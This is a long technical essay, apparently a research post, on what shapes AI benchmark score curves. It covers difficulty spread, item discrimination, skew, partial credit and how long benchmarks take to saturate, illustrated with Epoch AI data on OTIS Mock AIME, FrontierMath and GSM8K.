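Mixing easy and hard items produces a shallow curve even when each group's own curve is steep. Suppose an exam takes half its items from GSM8K and half from OTIS Mock AIME, two mathematics tests whose fitted midpoints are 30 index points apart. Based on the average of the two fitted curves, the exam score would take about 35 index points to rise from 20% to 80%, the same as WeirdML. GSM8K alone takes 23 index points, and OTIS Mock AIME alone takes 10.

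Ho and colleagues have this explanation in mind, and it probably accounts for part of the difference between a contest-style test such as OTIS Mock AIME and a broader one. But scores on the mixed exam would also nearly level off between its two halves, which a single slope would not show. We can't tell from WeirdML's slope of 0.08 whether the difficulty of its tasks has a wide, even spread, two separate clusters or some other pattern.

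### Weak items: BoolQ and ARC Challenge

A narrow difficulty spread doesn't guarantee a steep curve. Truong and colleagues estimated item difficulties for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and for the science questions in ARC Challenge:

| Benchmark | Difficulty spread | Standard deviation of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| HellaSwag | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.55 | 0.61 |

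The steepness of a benchmark's curve depends on more than the spread of item difficulty. If spread were all that mattered, BoolQ would have the steepest curve of the three benchmarks and would best separate models near its midpoint. But the item response method found no useful trend on BoolQ for models of up to 1 billion parameters, while it gave good predictions on ARC Challenge.

Item information, a standard quantity in test theory, helps to explain this. It measures how much one answer reveals about a model's ability. For an item with discrimination d and success rate p, it is

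**information = d² × p(1 − p)**

An item's information peaks when the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, which happens when the item's difficulty matches the model's ability. Information also grows with the square of discrimination, so an item with discrimination 2 provides up to 1 unit, while one with discrimination 0.5 provides at most 0.06. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. With 100 well-matched items, the standard error is 0.1 if they all have discrimination 2 and 0.4 if they all have discrimination 0.5.

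Truong and colleagues report that information per item on BoolQ is low and flat across the range of abilities. Similar items with high discrimination would give a tall, narrow peak, so the low, flat curve suggests weak discrimination. The wider variation in discrimination on ARC Challenge raises its information per item, because information depends on the square of discrimination, which gives extra weight to the most discriminating items. If the average discrimination were 1 on both benchmarks, that variation alone would give ARC Challenge about a third more information per item when the item's difficulty matches the model's ability.

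The variance formula shows how items with low discrimination can make a benchmark's curve shallow even when its difficulty spread is narrow. The paper doesn't give average discriminations, so this example uses invented values of 0.5 for BoolQ and 2 for ARC Challenge. With the published spreads, the benchmark slopes would be 0.50 and 1.71. BoolQ's curve would be less than a third as steep as ARC Challenge's, even though its difficulty spread is only about a third as wide.

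Noise makes the problem worse. On a two-option test, a model's score can only rise from 50% to 100%, so a given improvement in knowledge moves the score half as far as on a test without guessing, while the random error stays about as large. Ability estimates from most of the ten benchmarks correlate strongly with one another, but Truong and colleagues found that BoolQ's do not correlate strongly with the rest. This suggests that BoolQ's items mostly measured something other than the shared ability, or measured very little. Truong and colleagues also cite a follow-up study by Heineman and colleagues (2025) that found a low signal-to-noise ratio on BoolQ.

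#### Spreads on separate scales

The spreads of 0.19 and 0.55 may not be in the same units, because Truong and colleagues estimated ability separately on each benchmark and left a shared ability scale for future work. Each scale therefore has arbitrary units, which makes the size of each spread arbitrary too.

Because the same checkpoints were tested on both benchmarks, we could compare the spreads in units of training compute. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.2 to ability on BoolQ's scale and 1.1 on ARC Challenge's. BoolQ's spread would then equal almost a tenfold increase in compute, and ARC Challenge's would equal half of one on a log scale, so BoolQ would have the wider spread after all. These rates are invented too, but without real ones we can't tell from the published numbers which benchmark has the wider range of difficulty.

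Rescaling doesn't change the product of discrimination and spread, so using the product avoids the problem. We can use it to tell how much of a curve's width comes from the spread of item difficulty and how much comes from items whose success rates rise gradually with ability, but not how steep the curve would look on a scale shared with other benchmarks.

### One missing skill

Items of many kinds can become solvable together if they all require a skill that earlier models lacked. Extended reasoning before answering seems to have had this effect on OTIS Mock AIME. Several models in Epoch AI's table appear both with and without it:

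| Model | Index without → with reasoning | OTIS Mock AIME | Gain predicted by the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 136.2 → 139.2 | 22% → 58% | 20 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 136.3 → 140.2 | 29% → 71% | 25 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 138.1 → 142.5 | 36% → 78% | 25 points |

The scores rose by 36 to 42 points, much more than predicted. On FrontierMath, the same change left Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3% and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 5% to 10%. Long reasoning evidently gave these models much of what they had lacked for the contest problems, but not for most of the harder FrontierMath problems.

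A shared skill steepens the curve most if models acquire it at about the same level of general capability. If they acquire it at different levels, the pooled curve is flatter. OTIS Mock AIME shows both effects. Its curve is the steepest of the six but shallower than the jumps within individual models.

### Mixed subjects

A test that covers several subjects can have a shallow curve because the subjects differ in difficulty, or because models with the same general capability are good at different subjects. Rank correlations between benchmarks give a rough idea of how much the second effect matters. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories.

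The gap is small. As a rough estimate, replacing a test in one category with a test spread across categories would lower a slope of 0.27 to about 0.25 and hardly change a slope of 0.12. This assumes that capability varies between models by about 8 index points, as it does among the 85 models with OTIS Mock AIME scores, and that the rank correlations reflect real differences in ability, though they also reflect noise and the choice of models. The estimate suggests that mixing subjects flattens a curve mainly when some subjects are much harder than others.

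Some combinations of skills could matter more than others. Claude models are stronger at coding than at image tasks, while Ho and colleagues found that Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A benchmark that combined coding and image tasks could give Claude and Gemini models similar total scores for different reasons.

### Partial credit

Marking rules can change a curve's slope even when the tasks stay the same. For example, a task might have three parts, which become solvable at capabilities 3, 5 and 7. Under all-or-nothing marking, the task adds nothing to the score until a model reaches 7. With partial credit, it adds a third of its value at each of the three levels, so its contribution is spread over four units of capability.

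If all tasks have this structure, with sharp thresholds and a spread of 1 between tasks, all-or-nothing marking gives a benchmark slope of 1.8. Partial credit lowers the slope to 0.95 because the differences between parts add to the variance.

Differences in scoring may partly explain why ARC-AGI has a steeper fitted slope (0.21) than WeirdML (0.08). Ho and colleagues list ARC-AGI's metric as the percentage correct and WeirdML's as mean accuracy. In WeirdML, models write machine-learning programs, and a program that classifies most of the test data correctly earns most of the credit. A weak program can therefore score well above zero, and improving it raises the score gradually. Researchers could test this explanation by choosing a pass mark for each WeirdML task, counting passes and failures, and fitting the curve again.

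### Training for the benchmark

Developers can raise a benchmark's scores by training on similar problems, but this doesn't necessarily make the curve steeper. If every model gains the equivalent of 5 index points on one test, that test's curve moves 5 points to the left and keeps its slope. The curve steepens if stronger models get more of this training and flattens if weaker ones do.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models may be an example of the second case. All six score above the fitted curve for GSM8K, by 29 percentage points for the smallest and 10 for the largest. The 3-billion-parameter version scores 76%, while Meta's LLaMA-33B scores 44% with nearly the same index (108.7, compared with 109.1). The slope within the Qwen2.5-Coder family is about 0.08, compared with 0.12 for the whole table. Removing the family raises the midpoint by more than one index point but barely changes the overall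 slope.

These scores don't prove that Alibaba trained for GSM8K. Epoch AI notes that the index can underrate specialised models, and a family trained heavily on code may be better at word problems than its results elsewhere suggest. Epoch AI also says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, optimise more aggressively for benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues tested whether models generally do better on benchmarks that developers optimise for. They counted a benchmark as optimised for if any of eight major developers had publicly reported a score on it, then estimated every model's capability separately on the reported and unreported benchmarks. To keep difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks created in 2024 or later. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is about a fifth of a year's progress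 at the paper's estimated rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences that large, with an average p-value of 0.22. The test can't rule out a modest effect, and a published score is weak evidence that a developer trained for the benchmark. The test also compared levels of capability, so it provides little evidence about slopes.

### Designers choose the slope

The slope of a benchmark's curve depends largely on which items it includes. FrontierMath's problems, for example, come in tiers of difficulty. Using only one tier would probably produce a steeper curve than mixing them all. Adding more problems from the hardest tier would lower every model's score, even though the models would be no less capable.

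The mix of problems can even change which model leads, and no mathematical fact determines the right mix. Suppose one model solves 50% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and 10% of those in Tier 4, the hardest, while another solves 35% and 25%. The first model leads if Tier 4 makes up less than half the benchmark, and the second leads if it makes up more.

A curve can also rise steeply when many problems depend on the same technique. If 60 of 300 problems do, a model that learns the technique gains 20 percentage points at once. On a chart, this jump looks the same as a broad improvement in mathematics, and readers can tell the two apart only by checking which problems the model newly solved.

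The same gain in capability therefore raises scores by very different amounts on different benchmarks. According to the fitted curves, going from an index of 130 to 140 adds 54 percentage points on OTIS Mock AIME, about 6 on FrontierMath and 4 on GSM8K. The next table shows how large a gain in capability a 10-point gain in score represents.

| Benchmark | From 45% to 55% | From 85% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
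| OTIS Mock AIME | 1.5 index points | 4.5 index points |
| ARC-AGI | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| GSM8K | 3.3 | 9.8 |
| WeirdML | 5.0 | 15 |

The largest of these gains is ten times the smallest. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 index points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, the same 10-point gain in raw score could represent less than a third of a doubling in the middle of OTIS Mock AIME and three doublings near the top of WeirdML.

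Converting scores to the index reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Epoch AI intends a 10-point step to mean the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, but that assumes every benchmark follows a logistic curve. Stretching only the upper part of the index would make the curves of harder benchmarks shallower. It is therefore safer to compare the slopes of benchmarks with nearby midpoints, such as ARC-AGI and WeirdML, than those of benchmarks with midpoints far apart, such as GSM8K and FrontierMath.

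## How does the spread of difficulty set how long a benchmark's rise takes?

A steep benchmark curve means that a small gain in capability takes models from low scores to high ones. How many months that takes also depends on how fast capability is growing. The rise duration, which is the time the best available score takes to go from 10% to 90%, is therefore

**rise duration = 10–90% width / yearly gain in capability**

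For a logistic benchmark curve, the width is 4.39 divided by the benchmark slope. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading models gained 0.55 capability units a year from 2023 to late 2025. At that rate, a benchmark with a slope of 1, the value they assign to WinoGrande, takes about eight years to rise (4.39/0.55), and one with a slope of 4 takes about two.

The table repeats the calculation with the rates before and after the break they found in April 2024.

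| Yearly gain in capability units | Rise duration, slope 1 | Rise duration, slope 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.352 (before April 2024) | 12.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 0.55 (whole period) | 8.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.689 (after April 2024) | 6.4 years | 1.6 years |

Even the whole-period rate is uncertain. Its 95% range is 0.45 to 0.67, which puts the slope-4 rise anywhere between 1.6 and 2.4 years.

Difficulty spread enters through the variance formula. If all items have discrimination a,

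rise duration ≈ 2.42 × √(spread² + π²/(3a²)) / yearly gain

Suppose the items have discrimination 8 per capability unit, somewhat steeper than the whole curve of OTIS Mock AIME, which has a slope of about 6 in these units. At 0.55 units a year, the rise takes this long:

| Difficulty spread (capability units) | Rise duration |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 year |
| 0.25 | 1.5 years |
| 0.5 | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 4.5 years |

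Doubling the spread of item difficulty from 0.5 to 1 nearly doubles the time a benchmark's score takes to rise. With no spread, the rise still takes a year because each item's curve is gradual.

### The width in compute

The same width can be given as a multiple of training compute. Ho and colleagues found that, on average across three LLaMA families, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 capability units if training methods stay the same. At that rate, a slope-4 benchmark takes about 700 times as much compute to rise, or 2.8 orders of magnitude (powers of ten). The multiple ranges from 240 to 9,500 across the three families. A slope-1 benchmark takes 11.4 orders of magnitude at the average rate.

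Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stayed fixed, better training methods would add about 0.3 capability units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.3 units a year, a slope-4 benchmark's rise would take 3.7 years.

### Predictions for six benchmarks

In a plain-language account of the method, Epoch AI describes the slope as a measure of how quickly a benchmark saturates. But the slope determines that speed only if the pace of progress is fixed.

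The next table converts the six slopes from the previous section into durations, using the frontier's gain of about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and 14 a year since September 2024.

| Benchmark | 10–90% width (index points) | Rise at 8 points a year | Rise at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME | 16 | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| ARC-AGI | 21 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 27 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
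| GSM8K | 37 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| WeirdML | 55 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| WinoGrande | 97 | 12 | 6.9 |

OTIS Mock AIME has the best-documented rise. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rose from 10% in July 2024 to 91% in August 2025. The rise took just over a year, and the prediction was 14 months. The agreement is encouraging but not a real test, because the slope was fitted to these same scores.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

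Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose about as quickly, but Epoch AI changed the problems along the way. When the tier launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese technology site QbitAI (2026). GPT-5 Pro later solved 6 of 48 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%, which corresponds to 42 of the 43.

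The old scores are too low to compare with the new one. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* says that 40% of the old Tier 4 problems had errors, so a perfect model might have scored only 60%. To allow for this, Epoch AI rescales old scores, which amounts to dividing them by 0.6. The last column uses the same rescaling.

| Date | Model | Reported score | Estimated score without faulty problems |
|---|---|---|---|
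| July 2025 | Best at launch | 5% | 8% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 21% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 63% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 98% |

The score appears to rise by 60 points in the last six months without the correction, but by 35 points with it. The correction is rough because it assumes that no model gets credit on a faulty problem. Epoch AI had also repaired individual problems earlier. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that a grading fix in January 2026 credited GPT-5 Pro with a problem it had solved.

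With so few problems, luck also affects the score. Two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six problems, but together they solved eight. The estimated score passed 10% between July and October 2025 and passed 90% between March and September 2026, so the rise took between 5 and 14 months.

The results for GPT-5.4 Pro don't support the idea that the rise came from training on the benchmark's problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 old problems, but the model solved 25% of those and 55% of the ones Epoch AI had held back. Epoch AI did not find this difference statistically significant.

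### Comparing observed rises

Few published score histories run from exactly 10% to 90%. For comparison, the last column below shows how long a rise from 10% to 90% would take if log-odds rose throughout at their average pace between the two dates.

| Benchmark | First score | Last score | Implied rise duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | 8%, July 2025 | 98%, September 2026 | 10 months |
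| OTIS Mock AIME | 10%, July 2024 | 91%, August 2025 | 12 months |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, corrected | 16%, December 2024 | 88%, March 2026 | 18 months |
| GSM8K, models of 6 to 8 billion parameters | 11%, February 2023 | 84%, September 2024 | 22 months |

The slope of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 had predicted a two-year rise, but it was based on uncorrected scores, and Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the old problems in those tiers. Dividing the scores by 0.57, the share of problems without errors, raises GPT-5.4 Pro's score from 50% to 88% and makes the curve steeper, which explains why the rise was shorter than predicted.

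GSM8K dates from 2021 and is the oldest of these benchmarks. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on it by March 2023, so the table follows small models, whose scores were still low. Their scores rose more slowly than scores on the other benchmarks, but faster than expected from GSM8K's slope. Given that slope, going from 11% to 84% should have taken about 31 index points, but LLaMA-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the models at either end, are only 18 points apart. Part of the rise therefore reflects the Qwen2.5-Coder family's unusual strength on GSM8K.

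The table excludes ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles released in March 2026, because its score appears to depend on how few actions a model uses as well as on which levels it completes. The Japanese version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra used its actions more efficiently than a human baseline on 96% of levels. A model could therefore improve its score by using fewer actions on levels it could already complete.

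The software around the model also affects how long the rise takes. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the program that presents the puzzles and passes on the model's moves. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The best score at the benchmark's launch had been under 1%. The rise was therefore over in less than six months when measured with the harness that included OpenAI's features, but was still going on when measured with the standard one.

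### Working backwards from Tier 4

A known rise in score and a known rise in capability together put a limit on difficulty spread. On Tier 4, the corrected score went from 8% to 98%, which is a change in log-odds from −2.4 to 3.7, or 6.1 in total. The highest index value was 147.5 in July 2025, and Epoch AI puts Astra at 167, a gain of 19.5 points. (The trend line that Epoch AI fitted to earlier record-holders gives 165 for Astra's release date.)

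The benchmark slope is then 6.1/19.5, or about 0.31 per index point, and a logistic curve with that slope has a standard deviation of 5.8 points. The difficulty spread is therefore at most 5.8 index points, or about a quarter of a capability unit, and it is that large only if every item has a sharp threshold. The same calculation gives a limit of 6.7 points for OTIS Mock AIME and 23 for WeirdML.

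The estimate depends heavily on two extreme scores. If Astra had missed three problems instead of one, the limit would be 7.1 points. We can avoid the extremes by using the two models in the middle of the rise, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. They are 8.3 index points apart, and their corrected scores of 21% and 63% imply a limit of about 8 points. A limit between 5 and 8 points seems reasonable.

The estimate is also somewhat circular, because both versions of Tier 4 are among the 59 benchmarks used to calculate the index. A very high score on Tier 4 raises Astra's index value, which makes the gain in capability look larger and the curve look shallower. This would make the upper limit on spread too high, which is a safer error than making it too low.

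A more serious problem is that mathematical ability may have grown faster than general capability. Epoch AI gives the example of a model with a general index of 155 whose mathematics results are typical of a model at 160. If Astra were likewise 5 points ahead in mathematics, and the leading models of July 2025 were not, the limit would rise from 5.8 to 7.2. The calculation constrains the spread relative to progress in mathematics, which the general index only approximates.

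### Why dates distort the curve

A benchmark score that rises smoothly with capability can still jump when plotted against date, because capability reaches the public in steps, when developers release new models. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, and the record on the index rose from 130.0 to 136.6, about as much as the frontier now gains in half a year. The best score on OTIS Mock AIME rose from 10% to 47% on the same day. The fitted curve predicts nearly the same change, from 12% to 44%.

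By contrast, progress at the frontier slowed after March 2023. GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Claude 3 Opus then overtook it by only 0.3 points. A benchmark halfway through its rise would have seemed to stall that year, whatever the difficulties of its items.

Since then, models have set new records more often. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven or eight weeks. A score may therefore cross 10% or 90% a month or two later than it would have if capability had grown smoothly. That delay is negligible over an eight-year rise but large relative to a ten-month one.

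The pace between jumps also varies, depending on which models we count. Epoch AI estimates that the best non-reasoning models gained 6 index points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models. By the end of February 2025, the best non-reasoning model on OTIS Mock AIME, GPT-4.5, scored 38%, while the best reasoning model, o3-mini, had reached 77% on the same items. At 6 points a year, the benchmark's rise would take 2.7 years instead of 1.2.

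The 2024 acceleration also looks smaller on METR's time horizon. Epoch AI reports a 40% speed-up from October on that measure, compared with 90% on its own index.

A fast rise may therefore mean that the items are close together in difficulty or that the models improved quickly. A one-year rise implies a difficulty spread of at most 5.8 index points if the frontier gains 14 points a year, but at most 3.3 if it gains 8. Comparing two benchmarks that rose over the same period removes most of this ambiguity, because the pace of progress is the same for both. FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and OTIS Mock AIME are both mathematics tests, and their rises largely overlapped. FrontierMath's rise took about one and a half times as long, so its curve is probably about one and a half times as wide.

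### Which benchmarks saturate sooner?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared 60 text benchmarks to find out what makes some of them lose their usefulness early. They didn't measure rise durations. Instead, they checked whether each benchmark could still separate the best models at a single point in time. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, called the result R, and defined

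saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five models are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are clearly separated. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Of those released in the previous two years, 43% had an index of at least 0.7, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. Age and the number of test items had the most consistent effects in a regression that combined the possible causes. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but only four benchmarks kept theirs private. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

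The effect of test size is partly built into the saturation index. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if a benchmark with N items had only √N. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 89%, the index is 0.95 with 100 items and 0.59 with 10,000, even though the distance left to the ceiling is the same.

The index can also be high when a benchmark's rise has hardly begun. If the top five models all score between 4% and 5% on a 100-item test, the index is 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and accept that they often can't distinguish it from saturation with their data. Stagnation could be one reason why so many recent benchmarks had high values.

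They suggest that age matters because developers keep optimising for the same fixed test. But age would matter even if nobody trained for any benchmark, because a fixed set of items eventually becomes too easy as frontier models improve. How soon that happens should depend on how hard the items were at release and how widely their difficulties varied, and the regression included neither variable.

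## What makes a benchmark curve lopsided?

The spread of item difficulty largely determines how much capability must increase for a benchmark score to rise from bottom to top. The skew determines how much of that increase is needed for the first half of the rise and how much for the second.

With sharp thresholds, a benchmark curve plotted against capability is steepest at the most common difficulty, where a small gain in capability lets a model pass the most additional items. The score reaches 50% at the median difficulty, because half the items lie below it. If the difficulties are spread symmetrically around a single peak, the median is also the most common difficulty, so the curve is steepest at 50%. A long tail of hard items pulls the median above the most common difficulty, so the curve is already flattening at 50%. A long tail of easy items has the opposite effect, and the curve is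 still getting steeper at 50%.

People's test scores depend on the items in a similar way. Lord (1952) pointed out in *A Theory of Test Scores* that a group's scores can skew in opposite directions on two tests of the same ability. The group would look mostly weak on one test and mostly strong on the other.

### A long tail of hard items

The Gumbel distribution, a lopsided hump with a long tail on one side, makes the effect easy to calculate. If item difficulties follow it, with the tail on the hard side, the share of items below capability t is

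F(t) = exp(−exp(−(t − m)/s))

where m is the commonest difficulty and s sets the spread, which is 1.28 × s. With sharp thresholds this is also the benchmark curve, and it is known as the Gompertz curve. At t = m the formula gives exp(−1), so the curve is steepest at a score of 37%.

If the tail is on the easy side, the curve is the mirror image, 1 − exp(−exp((t − m)/s)), which is steepest at a score of 63%. This is the asymmetric curve that best fitted the flour beetle data.

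The table compares three benchmarks with sharp thresholds, a mean difficulty of 5 and a difficulty spread of 1.5.

| Capability | Tail of hard items | Symmetric (normal) | Tail of easy items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| 3 | 4% | 9% | 10% |
| 4 | 27% | 25% | 21% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| 6 | 79% | 75% | 73% |
| 7 | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| 8 | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| 9 | 98% | 100% | 100% |

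With a tail of hard items, the score rises from 10% to 50% over 1.4 units of capability and from 50% to 90% over 2.2 units. The total of 3.6 units is the same as for a logistic curve with the same spread. If capability grows at a constant pace, skew of this size therefore hardly changes how long the score takes to rise from 10% to 90%, but more of that time is spent above 50%.

Suppose a forecaster draws a logistic curve through the first benchmark's scores at capability 3 and 4. That curve reaches 90% before capability 5.6, but the real one doesn't get there until capability 7. In log-odds, the Gompertz curve starts steep and flattens as it rises, so a logistic curve fitted to early scores predicts high scores too soon.

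Gradual items hide some of the skew. Logistic item curves are symmetric, so they add to the total variance without adding any skew. Skewness, the standard measure of lopsidedness, is 0 for a symmetric distribution and 1.14 for a Gumbel distribution with its tail on the hard side. For items of equal discrimination,

**skewness of the benchmark curve = skewness of difficulty × (spread² / total variance)^1.5**

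If difficulty spread accounts for only half the total variance, item difficulties with a skewness of 1.14 produce a benchmark curve with a skewness of 0.40. A nearly symmetric curve can therefore come from a strongly skewed set of items.

### How benchmarks acquire a tail

#### Removing items at launch

To make a benchmark last longer, its builders may discard items that current models already solve, as happened with HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam. This removes the easy end of the difficulty distribution but leaves the hard end unchanged.

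Suppose the difficulties of the draft items form a symmetric hump, each item has a sharp threshold, and the best current model solves 21% of the items. After the builders remove those, the curve is steepest at a score of 37%, like a Gompertz curve. If the model instead solves half the draft items, the remaining items become scarcer as difficulty rises from the launch level. Plotted from launch onwards, the curve is then steepest at the start and has no slow beginning.

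With gradual items, the filter also creates an apparent gain. A model that failed an item once may solve it on the next attempt. If the model scored P on the draft items in a single run, its expected score on the items it failed is

P × (1 − between-item share)

When P and the between-item share are both 50%, a model that has just failed every item on a benchmark would score 25% on a second run. Builders can reduce this effect by discarding any item that the model solves at least once in several attempts.

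The same formula works for a different model with the same score on the draft items, with error consistency between the two models in place of the between-item share. If error consistency were 0.3, the second model would score 35%. Filtering a benchmark with one company's model can therefore make a rival's equally capable model look better.

#### Adding a few very hard problems

Builders can also extend a benchmark's difficulty range by adding research-level problems. If these make up 10% of the items and are much harder than the rest, the score rises as usual to about 90%, then stalls until models start solving them. The result is closer to a plateau than to a Gompertz curve.

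Cost gives builders a reason to include only a few such problems. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) assumes that the cost of writing an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because fewer experts can write harder items. It supports this with pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. Workers' pay premium over their main job was about 28 percentage points higher on the hardest quarter of tasks than on the easiest quarter, controlling for field, credentials and experience. This is reasonable evidence that difficult evaluation work costs more, but the data contain no benchmark item difficulties, so they can't show how long a tail builders create.

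#### Faulty items and guessing

Items with wrong answer keys look extremely hard. If a quarter of the items have wrong keys and the difficulties of the rest are spread symmetrically, the score levels off at 75% and rises fastest at about 37%. On the old FrontierMath Tier 4, 40% of the problems had errors. If no model got credit on those problems and the difficulties of the rest were spread symmetrically, the curve would have been steepest at a reported score of 30%.

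Guessing has the opposite effect. On four-option questions, a symmetric curve runs from 25% to 100%, so its midpoint is 62.5% rather than 50%. An analyst who ignored the guessing floor could easily mistake the higher midpoint for evidence of a tail of easy items.

| Change to a symmetric benchmark | Score where the curve is steepest |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Remove the easiest 10% of items | 44% |
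| Remove the easiest 21% of items | 37% |
| Add very hard problems, making up 10% of the total | 45% |
| Faulty answer keys on 26% of items | 37% |
| Guessing among four options | 62.5% |

Faulty items and very hard ones look alike until models solve the hard ones. That could take years, so checking the answers to unsolved items is a better way to tell them apart.

### Is difficulty log-normal?

Esposito and Zhang write that two decades of research on human performance have established that item difficulties are approximately log-normal (their logarithms are normally distributed), with a long tail of items that few experts can answer. They add that AI benchmark results increasingly show a similar pattern.

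The evidence for this is weak. Esposito and Zhang's paper contains no item difficulties and cites two books for the claim about people. One, dated 2008 in their references, is a paperback release of Lord and Novick's *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968), which is too old to cover two decades of recent research. The other is Embretson and Reise's *Item Response Theory Foundations for Psychologists and Social Scientists* (2026), an introductory textbook on test theory. It might summarise such a finding, but Esposito and Zhang don't cite a specific dataset or passage in it.

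The claim also doesn't specify the scale. *Some Latent Trait Models*, a chapter of Lord and Novick's book, gives item difficulty in two forms, the usual b and Rasch's original exp(b). If b is normally distributed, exp(b) is log-normal, so a log-normal distribution on Rasch's scale is symmetric on the log-odds scale, and the benchmark curve plotted on the log-odds scale has no skew. Likewise, if the times humans take to complete tasks are log-normal in minutes, they are symmetric in log minutes, the scale METR uses for its time horizons.

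Difficulty could instead be log-normal on the log-odds scale itself, which would make the benchmark curve lopsided. But a log-normal quantity must be positive, and the log-odds scale has no natural zero, so the claim is not well defined until someone chooses a zero point. Esposito and Zhang describe difficulty as a ranking of items by how likely an expert is to answer correctly. This ranking gives the order of the items but not the distances between them, which determine the distribution's shape.

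Test theorists often assume that item difficulty, b, is normally distributed, but this is only a modelling choice. Lord writes that D. N. Lawley's early theory required normally distributed difficulties, while John Carroll's did not specify a distribution. *Item-response theory models*, a manual page for the statistics program Stan, suggests a normal distribution for difficulty and a log-normal one for discrimination.

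Esposito and Zhang are right that some benchmark items stay unsolved long after most of the others, but this also happens when difficulty is distributed symmetrically. With normally distributed difficulties, going from 90% to 99% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 85%. A slow finish is evidence of skew only if it is slower than the start. They also say that builders choose items mostly from the upper part of the range of possible questions. If so, a benchmark would not have the same difficulty distribution as the full range, even if the full range were log-normal. They list how difficulty distributions change on actual benchmarks as an open question.

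### Items with many steps

A benchmark curve can be lopsided even if all its items are equally difficult. Suppose an item has n steps and a model has to get every one right. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole item succeeds with probability

**pⁿ, where p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))**

For large n, the model needs a very high success rate on each step to get all n steps right. The chance of failing a step is then close to exp(−a(θ − b)), so the chance of getting all n right is close to exp(−n × exp(−a(θ − b))). This is a Gompertz curve whose steepest point is at θ = b + (log n)/a.

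For any n, the curve is steepest when p = n/(n + 1). The table gives the results for steps of discrimination 1.

| Steps | Success per step needed for 50% overall | Score where steepest | Capability from 10% to 50% | Capability from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 71% | 44% | 1.65 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 93% | 39% | 1.28 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 99.3% | 37% | 1.21 | 1.89 |
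| Gompertz limit | – | 37% | 1.20 | 1.88 |

Most of the change comes from the first few steps, and ten steps give nearly the full effect. Further steps mainly shift the curve towards higher capability. Going from 10 steps to 100 adds about 2.3 units of difficulty, and so does going from 100 to 1,000. This may be one reason METR's logarithmic time scale works, if longer tasks have proportionally more steps.

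The steps in a real task are often not independent. One missing insight can make several steps fail together, which makes the curve more like that of a single step. An agent that checks its work can also repair a failed step, so pⁿ may be lower than its actual chance of success.

Some items have the reverse structure, where any one of several routes is enough to reach the answer. If each of n independent routes works with probability p, the model solves the item with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches a mirrored Gompertz curve, which rises slowly at first.

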